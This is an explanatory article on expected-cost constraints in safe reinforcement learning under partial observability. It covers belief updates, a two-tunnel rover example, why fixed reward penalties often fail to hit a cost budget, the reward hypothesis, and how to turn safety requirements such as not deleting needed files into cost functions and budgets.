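# Expected-cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning under partial observability

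## Background: hidden state, belief and a budget on cost

In safe reinforcement learning, an expected-cost constraint limits the harm an agent may cause on average. The designer assigns a number, the cost, to each harmful event and adds up the costs over a whole run. The designer wants the behavior that does the task best among those whose average total cost stays within a stated budget. This is fairly straightforward when the agent can observe everything relevant around it, but many agents can't. A robot's cameras are imperfect, and a program that operates a website can read the page but not the database behind it. This condition is called partial observability, and it affects both what an agent can do to avoid harm and what a budget on harm means.

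### Reinforcement learning and the Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing at its task. Over many attempts, it learns to choose actions that bring more reward.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

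To compare policies, one needs a single figure for a whole run. The standard choice is the expected discounted reward,

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $t$ counts the steps and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 10 counts as about 8.2 if it arrives at step 20 and as about 1.3 if it arrives at step 200. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite in a run that never ends: if the reward is never more than 1 per step, the total can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here.

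A constrained MDP assigns each state-action pair a nonnegative cost $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward. The expected total cost $J_c(\pi)$ has the same form as $J_r(\pi)$, with $c$ in place of $r$. The problem is to maximize $J_r(\pi)$ among the feasible policies, which are those with $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $d$ is the budget. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every completed trip. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate before training, and the car may earn as much as it can without exceeding that rate.

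### Hidden state and belief

All of this assumes that the agent knows the state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state still changes according to $T$, and rewards and costs still depend on it, but the agent can't see it directly. Instead, when action $a$ leads to state $s'$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid s',a)$. The observation may be a blurred image, a sensor reading that is sometimes wrong, or a view of a small part of the environment.

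A single observation can fit many states, so what the agent saw and did earlier becomes useful again. The history at step $t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the run, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and a policy in a POMDP gives the probability of each action for each history. The number of possible histories grows quickly with $t$. With only two possible observations and three actions, there are about 121 million after ten steps.

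The belief is a more compact alternative. It is the probability distribution over hidden states, given the history, and the agent can update it after every step without going back to the beginning. If the belief was $b$, and the agent then took action $a$ and observed $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s'' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

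The inner sum is the predicted probability of each new state $s'$, given the old belief and the action, before the agent receives an observation. The factor $Z$ then weights each state by how likely the observation $o$ is in that state. The denominator is the total probability of observing $o$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe the belief as a sufficient statistic of the history. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the agent the same forecast of the future, so it does not need to remember which one occurred. The belief also stays the same size however long the run lasts, with one probability per state.

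Some actions are worth taking mainly because they improve the belief. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle at an intersection without traffic lights. The vehicle's goal is to cross quickly, but it may do better to slow down first and find out what the pedestrians intend.

### A rover in front of two tunnels

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a small numerical example. A rover in a cave has to reach the end of one of two tunnels. Tunnel A has the higher expected reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, while tunnel B is certainly free of rocks. Rocks damage the wheels, so crossing a rocky tunnel has a cost of 10 and crossing a clear one has a cost of 0. The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time. The budget on expected total cost is 5.

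Before any reading, the expected cost of tunnel A is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, exactly the budget. Now suppose the sensor reads "rocky". The terrain doesn't change while the rover looks at it, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities at 0.5 and only the weighting matters:

$$P(\text{rocky} \mid \text{reads "rocky"}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.8$$

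With this belief, the expected cost of entering tunnel A is $0.8 \times 10 = 8$. A "clear" reading gives a belief of $0.10/0.50 = 0.2$ and an expected cost of 2.

| What the rover has seen | Probability of seeing it | Belief that A is rocky | Expected cost of crossing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 0.5 | 5 |
| "Rocky" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| "Clear" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

The rover's actual cost is always either 10 or 0, never 8, 2 or 5. The 8 is the average cost over all the occasions when the sensor reads "rocky" and the rover goes in anyway.

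A second reading shows why the belief can replace the history. Assume that the sensor's errors are independent. Two "rocky" readings then raise the belief to $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.94, and the expected cost to 9.4. One "rocky" and one "clear" reading, in either order, return the belief to 0.5, so the rover has the same reason to enter the tunnel after either history.

### The constrained POMDP

A constrained POMDP puts the two extensions together: the state is hidden, and there is a budget on cost. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, state the problem over all history-dependent policies, a set they call $\Pi^{\text{hist}}$. In the notation used above, it reads:

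$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi^{\text{hist}}} \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

The cost inside the second sum depends on the true state $s_t$, not on the agent's belief about it. Scraping a wheel over a rock counts as damage whether or not the sensor detected the rock. Ho and colleagues allow several costs for different kinds of harm, each with its own threshold, and a feasible policy must stay within all of them.

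Most of the meaning of the constraint sits in the expectation sign $\mathbb{E}$. It averages over everything that can differ from one run to the next:

- the starting state, which here means whether tunnel A happens to be rocky
- the transitions, which are trivial for the rover but would matter if its wheels could slip
- the observations, including the misleading ones
- the policy's own randomness, if it sometimes chooses by chance

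Three policies for the rover illustrate this, with $\gamma = 1$ (no discounting). In 10% of runs, tunnel A is rocky but the sensor reads "clear". A rover that enters A only after a "clear" reading therefore hits rocks in 10% of runs, and its expected cost is 1. In another 40% of runs, the tunnel is rocky and the sensor correctly reads "rocky". If the rover also tosses a coin after each "rocky" reading and enters A on heads, it hits rocks in half of these runs too, and its expected cost rises to 3. A rover that always enters A has an expected cost of 5. All three policies are feasible, the last only just. This policy meets the constraint even though the rover sometimes enters A when the expected cost under its belief is 8.

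Under that last policy, half of all runs cost 10, twice the budget. The policy still satisfies the constraint, which limits the average cost over runs. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that an expected budget does not guarantee safety in any individual run.

Papers differ in what they average over, and this can decide whether a policy is feasible. *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) requires the expected cost to stay within the limit for every starting state, whereas Zaccaria and colleagues also average over the starting states. Under the stricter rule, the rover may not always take tunnel A, because the expected cost is 10 when the tunnel is rocky. It may still use the policy of entering only after a "clear" reading, because the sensor wrongly reads "clear" in a rocky tunnel 20%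 of the time, which gives an expected cost of 2.

Papers also differ in what they discount. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) discounts the reward but not the costs. Zaccaria and colleagues discount both, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost of 10 at step 200 uses up only 1.3 of the budget. A value of $d$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the costs are discounted.

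### Where the formalism comes from

The constrained MDP is older than its use in AI safety. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which deals with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. In 2008, Isom and colleagues gave an exact method for small problems with hidden state. One of their engineering examples was the maintenance of bridges and airframes, where inspections are imperfect and the owner wants the lowest lifetime cost subject to a failure probability of something like one in a million. Another was the sharing of radio spectrum, for which Zhao and Swami had proposed a constrained POMDP in 2007. Constrained MDPs entered mainstream AI safety in November 2019, when Ray, Achiam and Amodei at OpenAI published *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*.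 They proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the main formalism for safe exploration, which addresses the problem that an agent learning by trial and error will sometimes try something dangerous. They wanted safety requirements kept apart from the reward, partly because nobody can work out in advance which penalty in the reward would produce a given level of safety.

### Why deployed agents fit the model

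Many real robot tasks fit the POMDP model. Lauri and colleagues list noisy sensing, imperfect control and changes in the environment as defining features of these tasks. For a robot that moves among people and furniture using noisy cameras, the positions of the objects around it are hidden state, the camera images are observations, and a designer might assign a cost of 1 to each collision. The hidden state can include parts of the robot itself, such as the true angles of its joints. An exact belief over all of this is usually impractical to compute, so in practice the policy often works from a compact summary of the history.

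Software agents also have only partial access to their surroundings, though this is less obvious. A web agent, for example, is a language model that carries out a user's instructions by clicking and typing in a browser. *AMBER* (2026), a method for training such agents, models the task as a POMDP in which the agent receives a screenshot or a structured description of the page and chooses its next action based on the full history. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists some of what the page leaves out, including hidden browser state, the state of the server, and updates that arrive later. It then makes the simplifying assumption that the next page depends only on the current page and the action. This is reasonable for reducing the number of calls to the language model, which is the paper's purpose, but it would be a bad simplification for a safety budget because facts on the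 server often determine whether an action does harm.

The hidden part of the state can be enormous. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in a company's digital workspace, where the state may consist of the contents of millions of files, along with service configurations and system logs. No language model can process all of that at once, and access rules would forbid much of it. Some of the agent's actions, such as deleting a resource, may also be irreversible. Suppose a designer assigns a cost of 1 to each deletion of a record that somebody still needed. Deleting an obsolete record then has a cost of 0 and deleting one in daily use has a cost of 1, but the agent may see the same success message in both cases.

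*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats text generation as a constrained MDP, in which each new word or word fragment is an action and the constraints limit harmful language. Nothing is hidden at this level, because the model has access to all the preceding text. Hidden state arises when the text becomes a command to another system, whose state the model can only infer from the output it receives.

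## Why a limit on cost and not a penalty in the reward

The obvious alternative to a budget is to charge the agent for harm. The designer picks a weight $\beta$ before training, subtracts the weighted cost from the reward at every step, and trains the agent on the result:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\, c(s,a)$$

A fixed penalty turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one that any reinforcement learning algorithm can handle. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a version of this approach, PPOCost, among the usual alternatives to constrained methods.

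The rover example shows what can go wrong with a penalty. Suppose tunnel A is worth 4 points more than tunnel B, the rover takes one sensor reading before it chooses, and the budget is 3 instead of 5. Entering A after a "rocky" reading gains 4 points and loses $8\beta$, so A is the better choice only if $\beta$ is below 0.5. After a "clear" reading the loss is $2\beta$, so A is the better choice if $\beta$ is below 2.

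| Weight $\beta$ | Best policy under the penalty | Expected cost | Expected extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Always enter A | 5 | 4 |
| Between 0.5 and 2 | Enter A only after "clear" | 1 | 2 |
| Above 2 | Never enter A | 0 | 0 |

None of these policies has an expected cost equal to the budget of 3. The earlier policy of tossing a coin after every "rocky" reading does, and it earns 3 extra points, the most that any feasible policy can earn. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 skips this policy and moves the expected cost from well over the budget to well under it.

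### Choosing the weight

Ray and colleagues point out that an agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty weight is too small and may fail to learn anything if it is too large. We can calculate the critical weights for the rover, but only because the example supplies every probability. A designer who trains an agent by trial and error usually doesn't have those probabilities, and so can't work out the right weight in advance.

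The right weight also changes when the task does. If the rover's operators decide that tunnel A is worth 8 points more than B, the critical weights double to 1 and 4. With a weight of 0.8, the rover used to stay out of A after a "rocky" reading, but now it enters every time. The budget of 3 needs no adjustment. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found a similar sensitivity to changes in cost, in a task where an agent should explore widely but stay out of holes. When each hole had a lower cost, the method needed a larger weight to get similar results.

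A penalty weight does imply a level of risk, but someone has to work it out. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 for a completed trip and loses 99 for a collision. It breaks even at one collision in 100 trips, so a car that crashes slightly less often than that scores higher than a parked one. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes comparing such break-even points with the risk that people would accept. This is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues applied to reward functions from 19 publications on autonomous driving. Most of the functions failed the first three checks, which include this one. They also found that designers commonly tuned their rewards by trial and error.

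Finding a penalty weight by trial and error can take several training runs. In *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a neural network to recognize handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its connections. They penalized the share of connections kept and searched for the penalty's weight by bisection, each time trying a value between the two closest misses, until the share was within one percentage point of 50%. The search took seven full training runs.

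| Run | Weight | Connections kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

The example is weaker than it looks because the second run already met the limit, with 99.97% accuracy on the training data against 99.99% for the last run. The five extra runs brought the network closer to the target but hardly improved it, and the final network is half a point over the limit.

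Another of their experiments is better evidence for using a constraint. A simple classifier had to sort 400 points into two classes while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights between 0 and 100. Every weight up to 1 left the average at 54% or lower, and every weight from 2.15 upwards raised it to about 75% or more. At 2.15 the classifier met the requirement but was right only 74% of the time. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training until the constraint holds, reached the 70% target with 84% accuracy. The step size of the adjustment also has to be chosen, but 15 of the same 20 values worked for it. The method settled on a weight of 1.83, which lies between two of the weights they had tried, and Ramirez and colleagues grant that a finer sweep might well have found a suitable value. But the suitable range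 was narrow, and nobody could have known in advance where it was.

They argue that a budget makes designers easier to hold accountable, and this argument doesn't depend on any experiment. A budget of 3 means that the agent's expected cost should be at most 3, and other people can check whether it is. Raising the budget to 4 visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 0.6 to 0.4 looks like routine tuning, but it raises the rover's expected cost from 1 to 5.

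### During training and across tasks

Ray and colleagues also object that even a penalty weight that eventually leads to safe behavior does nothing to keep harm within the limit while the agent is learning. This matters a great deal for a robot that learns among people, though little in a simulator.

Constrained methods have only partly overcome the problem with fixed penalties. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a study of legged robots, notes that methods that adjust the penalty weight during training start it near zero, so many updates pass before it is high enough to enforce the constraint. A fixed penalty avoids this delay because it applies in full from the first step. The study also cites a four-legged robot that was trained with a method designed for constrained problems but still violated its constraints about 300 times per 1,000 episodes.

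Ray and colleagues also conjecture that prohibitions carry over from one task to another more easily than goals do. A reward function for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, whereas "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested something close to this by inferring constraints from one simulated walking robot and imposing them on two others, one that had to move in a circle and a copy of the first with two of its legs disabled. Constraints from two baseline methods kept the new robots' costs at zero, but these robots earned even less reward than robots trained without constraints. A prohibition can therefore carry over and still be far too broad. Separating prohibitions from the reward helps only if the cost function describes them correctly, and designers can get a cost function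 wrong just as they can a reward function.

### When no weight gives the right answer

In some problems, the right penalty weight doesn't exist. Ramirez and colleagues give a small example, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova. The task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best permitted point is where the sine reaches its limit, $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is $x^* \approx 0.52$, where the cosine is about 0.87.

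Now replace the limit with a penalty and minimize

$$P_c(x) = \cos x + c \sin x .$$

The second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative inside the interval, so the curve bulges upwards and its minimum is at one of the ends. The curve's value is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is within the limit but has the worst cosine in the interval. If $c$ is 1, the two ends tie, so no weight leads to $x^*$.

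Constrained optimization theory gives a "correct" weight for this problem, the Lagrange multiplier $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, which is about 0.58 for $\epsilon = 0.5$. With this weight, the curve is level at $x^*$ because $x^*$ is the top of the bulge, so the solution to the constrained problem becomes the worst point available.

In principle, reinforcement learning avoids this problem because an agent can mix policies. If one policy has an expected cost of 1 and another has 5, an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between them has an expected cost of 3, and its expected reward is also halfway between theirs. This holds with or without hidden state. On a plot of reward against cost, mixtures of two policies lie on the straight line between them, so mixing fills any dent in the trade-off curve. The problem remains for agents that are not allowed to randomize,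 and it can return when a neural network cannot represent the mixture.

The straight line brings a difficulty of its own. When the weight matches its slope, every policy along the line gets the same score. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) has an example small enough to work through by hand. There are two states, left and right. An agent in the left state can stay there or move right, and an agent in the right state can only stay. Each step brings a reward and also a safety score, which must average at least 0:

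- staying left: reward 0, safety score 0
- moving from left to right: reward 1, safety score −1
- staying right: reward 1, safety score 1

Subtracting the safety score from 1 would turn it into a nonnegative cost with a budget of 1. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts, and nothing is hidden. Let the agent start on the left with probability 0.75, and let $p$ be the probability that it stays there. Then

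$$\text{reward} = 0.75(1-p) + 0.25, \qquad \text{safety score} = -0.75(1-p) + 0.25 .$$

The safety score is at least 0 when $p \ge 2/3$. Reward falls as $p$ rises, so the best feasible policy stays left with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. An agent that cannot randomize must always stay left, which earns only 0.25. Always moving right would earn 1, but its safety score of −0.5 is not allowed.

A penalty designer would add the safety score to the reward with some weight $\lambda$ and maximize the sum:

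| Policy | Reward | Safety score | Sum with $\lambda=0.5$ | Sum with $\lambda=1$ | Sum with $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move right ($p=0$) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay left with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stay left ($p=1$) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Any weight below 1 selects the forbidden policy, and any weight above 1 selects the overcautious one. The correct Lagrange multiplier is 1, and at that weight the maximum of the sum is 0.5, which is what the best feasible policy earns. But all three policies reach 0.5, as does every other value of $p$, so maximizing the sum does not identify the best feasible policy.

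Szepesvári explains why this was unavoidable. Once the weight is fixed, the problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. If every deterministic policy is either infeasible or suboptimal in the constrained problem, a fixed weight can't single out the best policy. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob chooses each move with probability 1/3, all her strategies have the same expected winnings, so knowing this doesn't help her choose one. She should still play at random, because Bob could exploit any other strategy.

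This matters only up to a point. Altman's book shows that a finite constrained MDP with a single budget has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state. Szepesvári also concedes that random choices can be hard to justify. A website's customer or a passenger in a self-driving car may reasonably ask why a choice that affected them was made at random. If the designer rules out randomness, a penalty weight above 1 finds the best remaining policy in the two-state example. The constrained problem then becomes harder in general. Even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

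*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a more practical task and offers a remedy. An agent monitoring two regions has to spend at least a third of its time in each, and should spend the rest at a base between them. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

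Now suppose that each moment at the base earns 1, and each moment in the two regions earns $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ respectively. If both weights are below 1, the agent does best to return to the base at every opportunity. This takes up half its time and leaves too little to meet the requirement for more than one region. If either weight is above 1, the agent does best to stay permanently in the region with the larger weight. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward. So no linear combination of the rewards makes the agent's best behavior coincide with the task.

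The remedy is to keep adjusting the weights after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the weights as part of the state and train a policy to act on any values they may take. While the agent works, a simple rule raises the weight of a region it has visited too little and lowers the weight of one it has visited more than necessary. The weights thus record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement, and changes in them switch it from one behavior to another. None of these behaviors solves the task alone, but under certain assumptions the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1. In a larger test with four regions and minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

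This guarantee applies to averages over a very long run, so it is of little use to an agent whose runs are short. The rule also depends on measuring, during operation, how well the agent is meeting each requirement. That is easy when the requirement is to be in a certain region, but an agent that can't tell whether it has just deleted a needed record can't measure how well it is avoiding such deletions.

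### Where a fixed weight is enough

Penalties work much better when the aim is to forbid something entirely. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in systems without randomness where certain failure states must never occur, some finite penalty on failure always makes the optimal behavior both safe and as good at the task as safety permits. Any larger penalty also works, so the designer doesn't have to hit a narrow range. Designers often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, but in theory they can simply choose a high one. In practice, a needlessly high penalty can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems.

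*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, appears to contradict this. In its example, an agent can stay put and earn nothing, or take a risky action that earns $G$ with probability $1-\epsilon$ and violates a constraint with probability $\epsilon$. With a penalty of $M$ on the violation, the risky action is worth $(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon M$, so the agent takes it whenever

$$M < \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,G}{\epsilon} .$$

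If $G$ is 10 and the violation has a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 9,990. At one in a million, it has to exceed almost 10 million. The two results are compatible, because a large enough penalty exists for each value of $\epsilon$. *SARC* adds that no single penalty works for all of them. A designer often doesn't know how rare the violation is, and hidden state makes this worse. The rocks in tunnel A don't move, so the rover's world is deterministic in the sense that Massiani and colleagues require, but the outcome of entering the tunnel is still uncertain given what the rover can observe.

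The result can also weaken when an algorithm adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, as many do to make the agent explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a follow-up to *Safe Value Functions*, proves that with this bonus, a large enough penalty makes the agent only approximately safe, to within any tolerance the designer chooses.

A penalty can easily enforce a ban because a ban lies at one end of the trade-off between reward and cost. Any weight above 2 keeps the rover out of tunnel A. A budget of 3 lies between the ends, where no weight reliably produces a policy with that expected cost.

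A fixed weight can enforce such a budget if it applies only to the excess over the budget. The designer then maximizes

$$J_r(\pi) - \rho\,\max\bigl(0,\; J_c(\pi) - d\bigr) .$$

For the rover, each unit of expected cost between 1 and 5 adds at most half a point of reward. If $\rho$ is above 0.5, going over the budget loses more than it gains and staying under it gives up reward with no benefit, so the best policy has an expected cost of exactly 3. This result depends on the penalty's sharp corner at $d$. If the designer squares the excess, the best policy overshoots the budget by $0.25/\rho$. The overshoot is 0.25 for a weight of 1 and 0.025 for a weight of 10, and no finite weight brings it to zero. *CSPO* (2026) states the general rule that smooth penalties typically need a weight that grows without bound, and that only certain penalties with a corner are exact at a finite weight.

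Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism and count them as constrained methods, because the penalty formula contains the budget $d$. The formula also compares the budget with an average over all runs, so the designer can't simply write the penalty into the reward for each step.

### The reward hypothesis

A more principled defense of penalties starts from Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If this hypothesis is right, a designer who needs a separate budget hasn't found the correct reward yet.

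Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, so the result also covers agents that can't see the state. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
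- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, this remains so when the same third option replaces each of them with the same probability.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before A and before B scales the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor that depends only on that experience.

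Preferences based on a budget can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues show this with a two-step decision, and the rover example shows it too. With a budget of 3, always entering tunnel A is infeasible, so the coin-tossing policy is better. Now suppose the operators send the rover through tunnel B in a randomly chosen half of all runs, whatever the policy. This halves the expected costs and extra points of both policies. Always entering A when free to choose now has an expected cost of 2.5, which is within the budget, and earns 2 extra points, while the coin-tossing policy earns 1.5. The preference has reversed, although the operators made the same change to both options.

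Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a preference which reverses like this is not a sensible goal. This objection has some merit, because the reversal happens when harmless runs leave room under the limit for harmful ones, and a designer who cares about rocks hitting wheels may not want that. But the designer often doesn't get to choose. If a regulator permits a certain number of incidents per thousand trips, harmless trips do leave room for incidents on other trips, whether or not that makes sense as a preference.

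Whether a reward can replace a constraint also depends on what the reward is meant to do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that no single reward depending only on the current state and action can rank all policies as a constrained objective does, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies. But if the designer only needs the reward to rank one particular policy first, such a reward always exists, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate consider the full ranking more important because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This is a good reason, but it doesn't help a designer who would accept any reward that works.

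### Preferences and requirements

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties rather than constraints for soft preferences and for quantities that have no clear threshold. For example, a robot should use less energy, but there is often no clear level at which its use becomes unacceptable, so a hard limit would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that a moderately tuned penalty is often good enough, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may violate it on new data. Even in the cosine example, the plain Lagrangian method needs an extra damping term to reach $x^*$.

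A penalty is also the natural choice when harm has an agreed price. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the terms of a driving reward in a currency. The weight on a dented bumper is then the repair bill, which has a meaning independent of any training run. The designer gives up control over how many bumpers the car dents. That is acceptable if the owner would pay for each one, but a penalty would be a poor fit for injuries to pedestrians.

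Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A designer can set the budget at this point, whereas a fixed penalty still applies below it and makes the agent give up reward for no real benefit. This argument is convincing for a limit on motor temperature, but less so for collisions, where fewer is always better. An agent constrained only by a budget of three collisions will use all three if they increase its reward even slightly. The designer can prevent this by keeping the budget and adding a modest penalty to the reward, so that the agent causes harm within the limit only when it gains enough by it.

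## Turning a safety requirement into a cost and a budget

A safety requirement usually starts as a sentence, such as "the agent must not lose files that people need". A constrained POMDP instead needs a cost function and a numerical budget $d$. To convert the requirement, the designer names the hazard, defines a recordable event, assigns a cost to the event, chooses the period over which costs add up, and sets the budget. One example is an agent that cleans up a company's shared drive by deleting files that look obsolete. It does 10,000 jobs a day, and each job is one run.

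### From a hazard to a recorded event

A hazard is a circumstance that can lead to harm. Aviation engineers look for hazards systematically in a functional hazard assessment, which *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, recommends doing before any detailed safety analysis. Engineers go through every function of an airplane, work out what would happen if it failed or malfunctioned, and classify the result by severity. They also look at combinations of failures, because failures that are minor on their own can be catastrophic together.

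The file-cleaning agent can go wrong in several ways. It may delete a file that somebody needs, or keep one that the law requires the company to erase. If it also moves files, it may put a confidential one where the wrong people can open it. A budget on lost files doesn't limit leaks, so each hazard needs its own entry on the list.

A computer can't log whether somebody needs a file, so the designer has to choose a loggable event as a proxy. One candidate is an employee's request, within 30 days, to get the file back. This is close to the real harm, but it misses people who don't notice the loss or don't complain. Another candidate is the deletion of a file that someone opened in the last 90 days. The computer can log this immediately, though most of these deletions may be harmless. If one in 50 leads to a request, a limit of 0.001 requests per run becomes a limit of 0.05 recent-file deletions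 per run. This conversion is valid only while the ratio holds, and training can change it. An agent that has learned not to delete recently opened files may instead delete old contracts that people need badly but open only once in five years.

The definition must also specify what counts as one event. By default, OpenAI's Safety Gym environments assign a cost of 1 to every step in which the robot does something unsafe. A robot that stands in a danger area for 30 steps therefore has a cost of 30, while one that crosses ten such areas, spending one step in each, has a cost of 10. The environments report a separate cost for each kind of hazard as well as an aggregate, which can be either the sum or a yes-or-no value. Ray and colleagues used the yes-or-no version in their experiments, so hitting two fragile objects in the same step added no more cost than hitting one. Each of these choices is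 defensible, but the same budget permits different behavior under each.

### What each event costs

The simplest cost is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a run with steps 0 to $H$ is then the expected number of violations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t\right] = \sum_{t=0}^{H} P(\text{violation at step } t) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of violations}]$$

The first equality holds even if one violation makes another more likely, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists a version of this constraint, with a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe state, among seven common formulations. The constraint's advantage is that safety engineers already use the budget's unit. A budget of 0.001 allows an average of one violation per 1,000 runs,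 and it also caps the probability of any violation in a run at 0.001.

Not all violations are equally bad, and a designer can express this with severity weights. Suppose the company can restore some deleted files from a backup but loses others permanently. The designer might give a recoverable loss a cost of 1 and a permanent loss a cost of 100, with a budget of 0.02 for the sum. Two very different agents then use up exactly the same budget:

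| Agent | Recoverable losses per run | Permanent losses per run | Weighted cost per run | Losses per day in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 200 recoverable |
| B | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 2 permanent |

A weight of 100 implies that the company does not mind which of these agents it gets. If that is true, for example because both kinds of loss can be measured in working hours, one weighted budget is enough. If the company would never accept agent B, it needs a separate budget for permanent losses, so that reducing recoverable losses cannot make room for more permanent ones. The same applies to harm to different people. A self-driving car with one budget for all injuries may protect its passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

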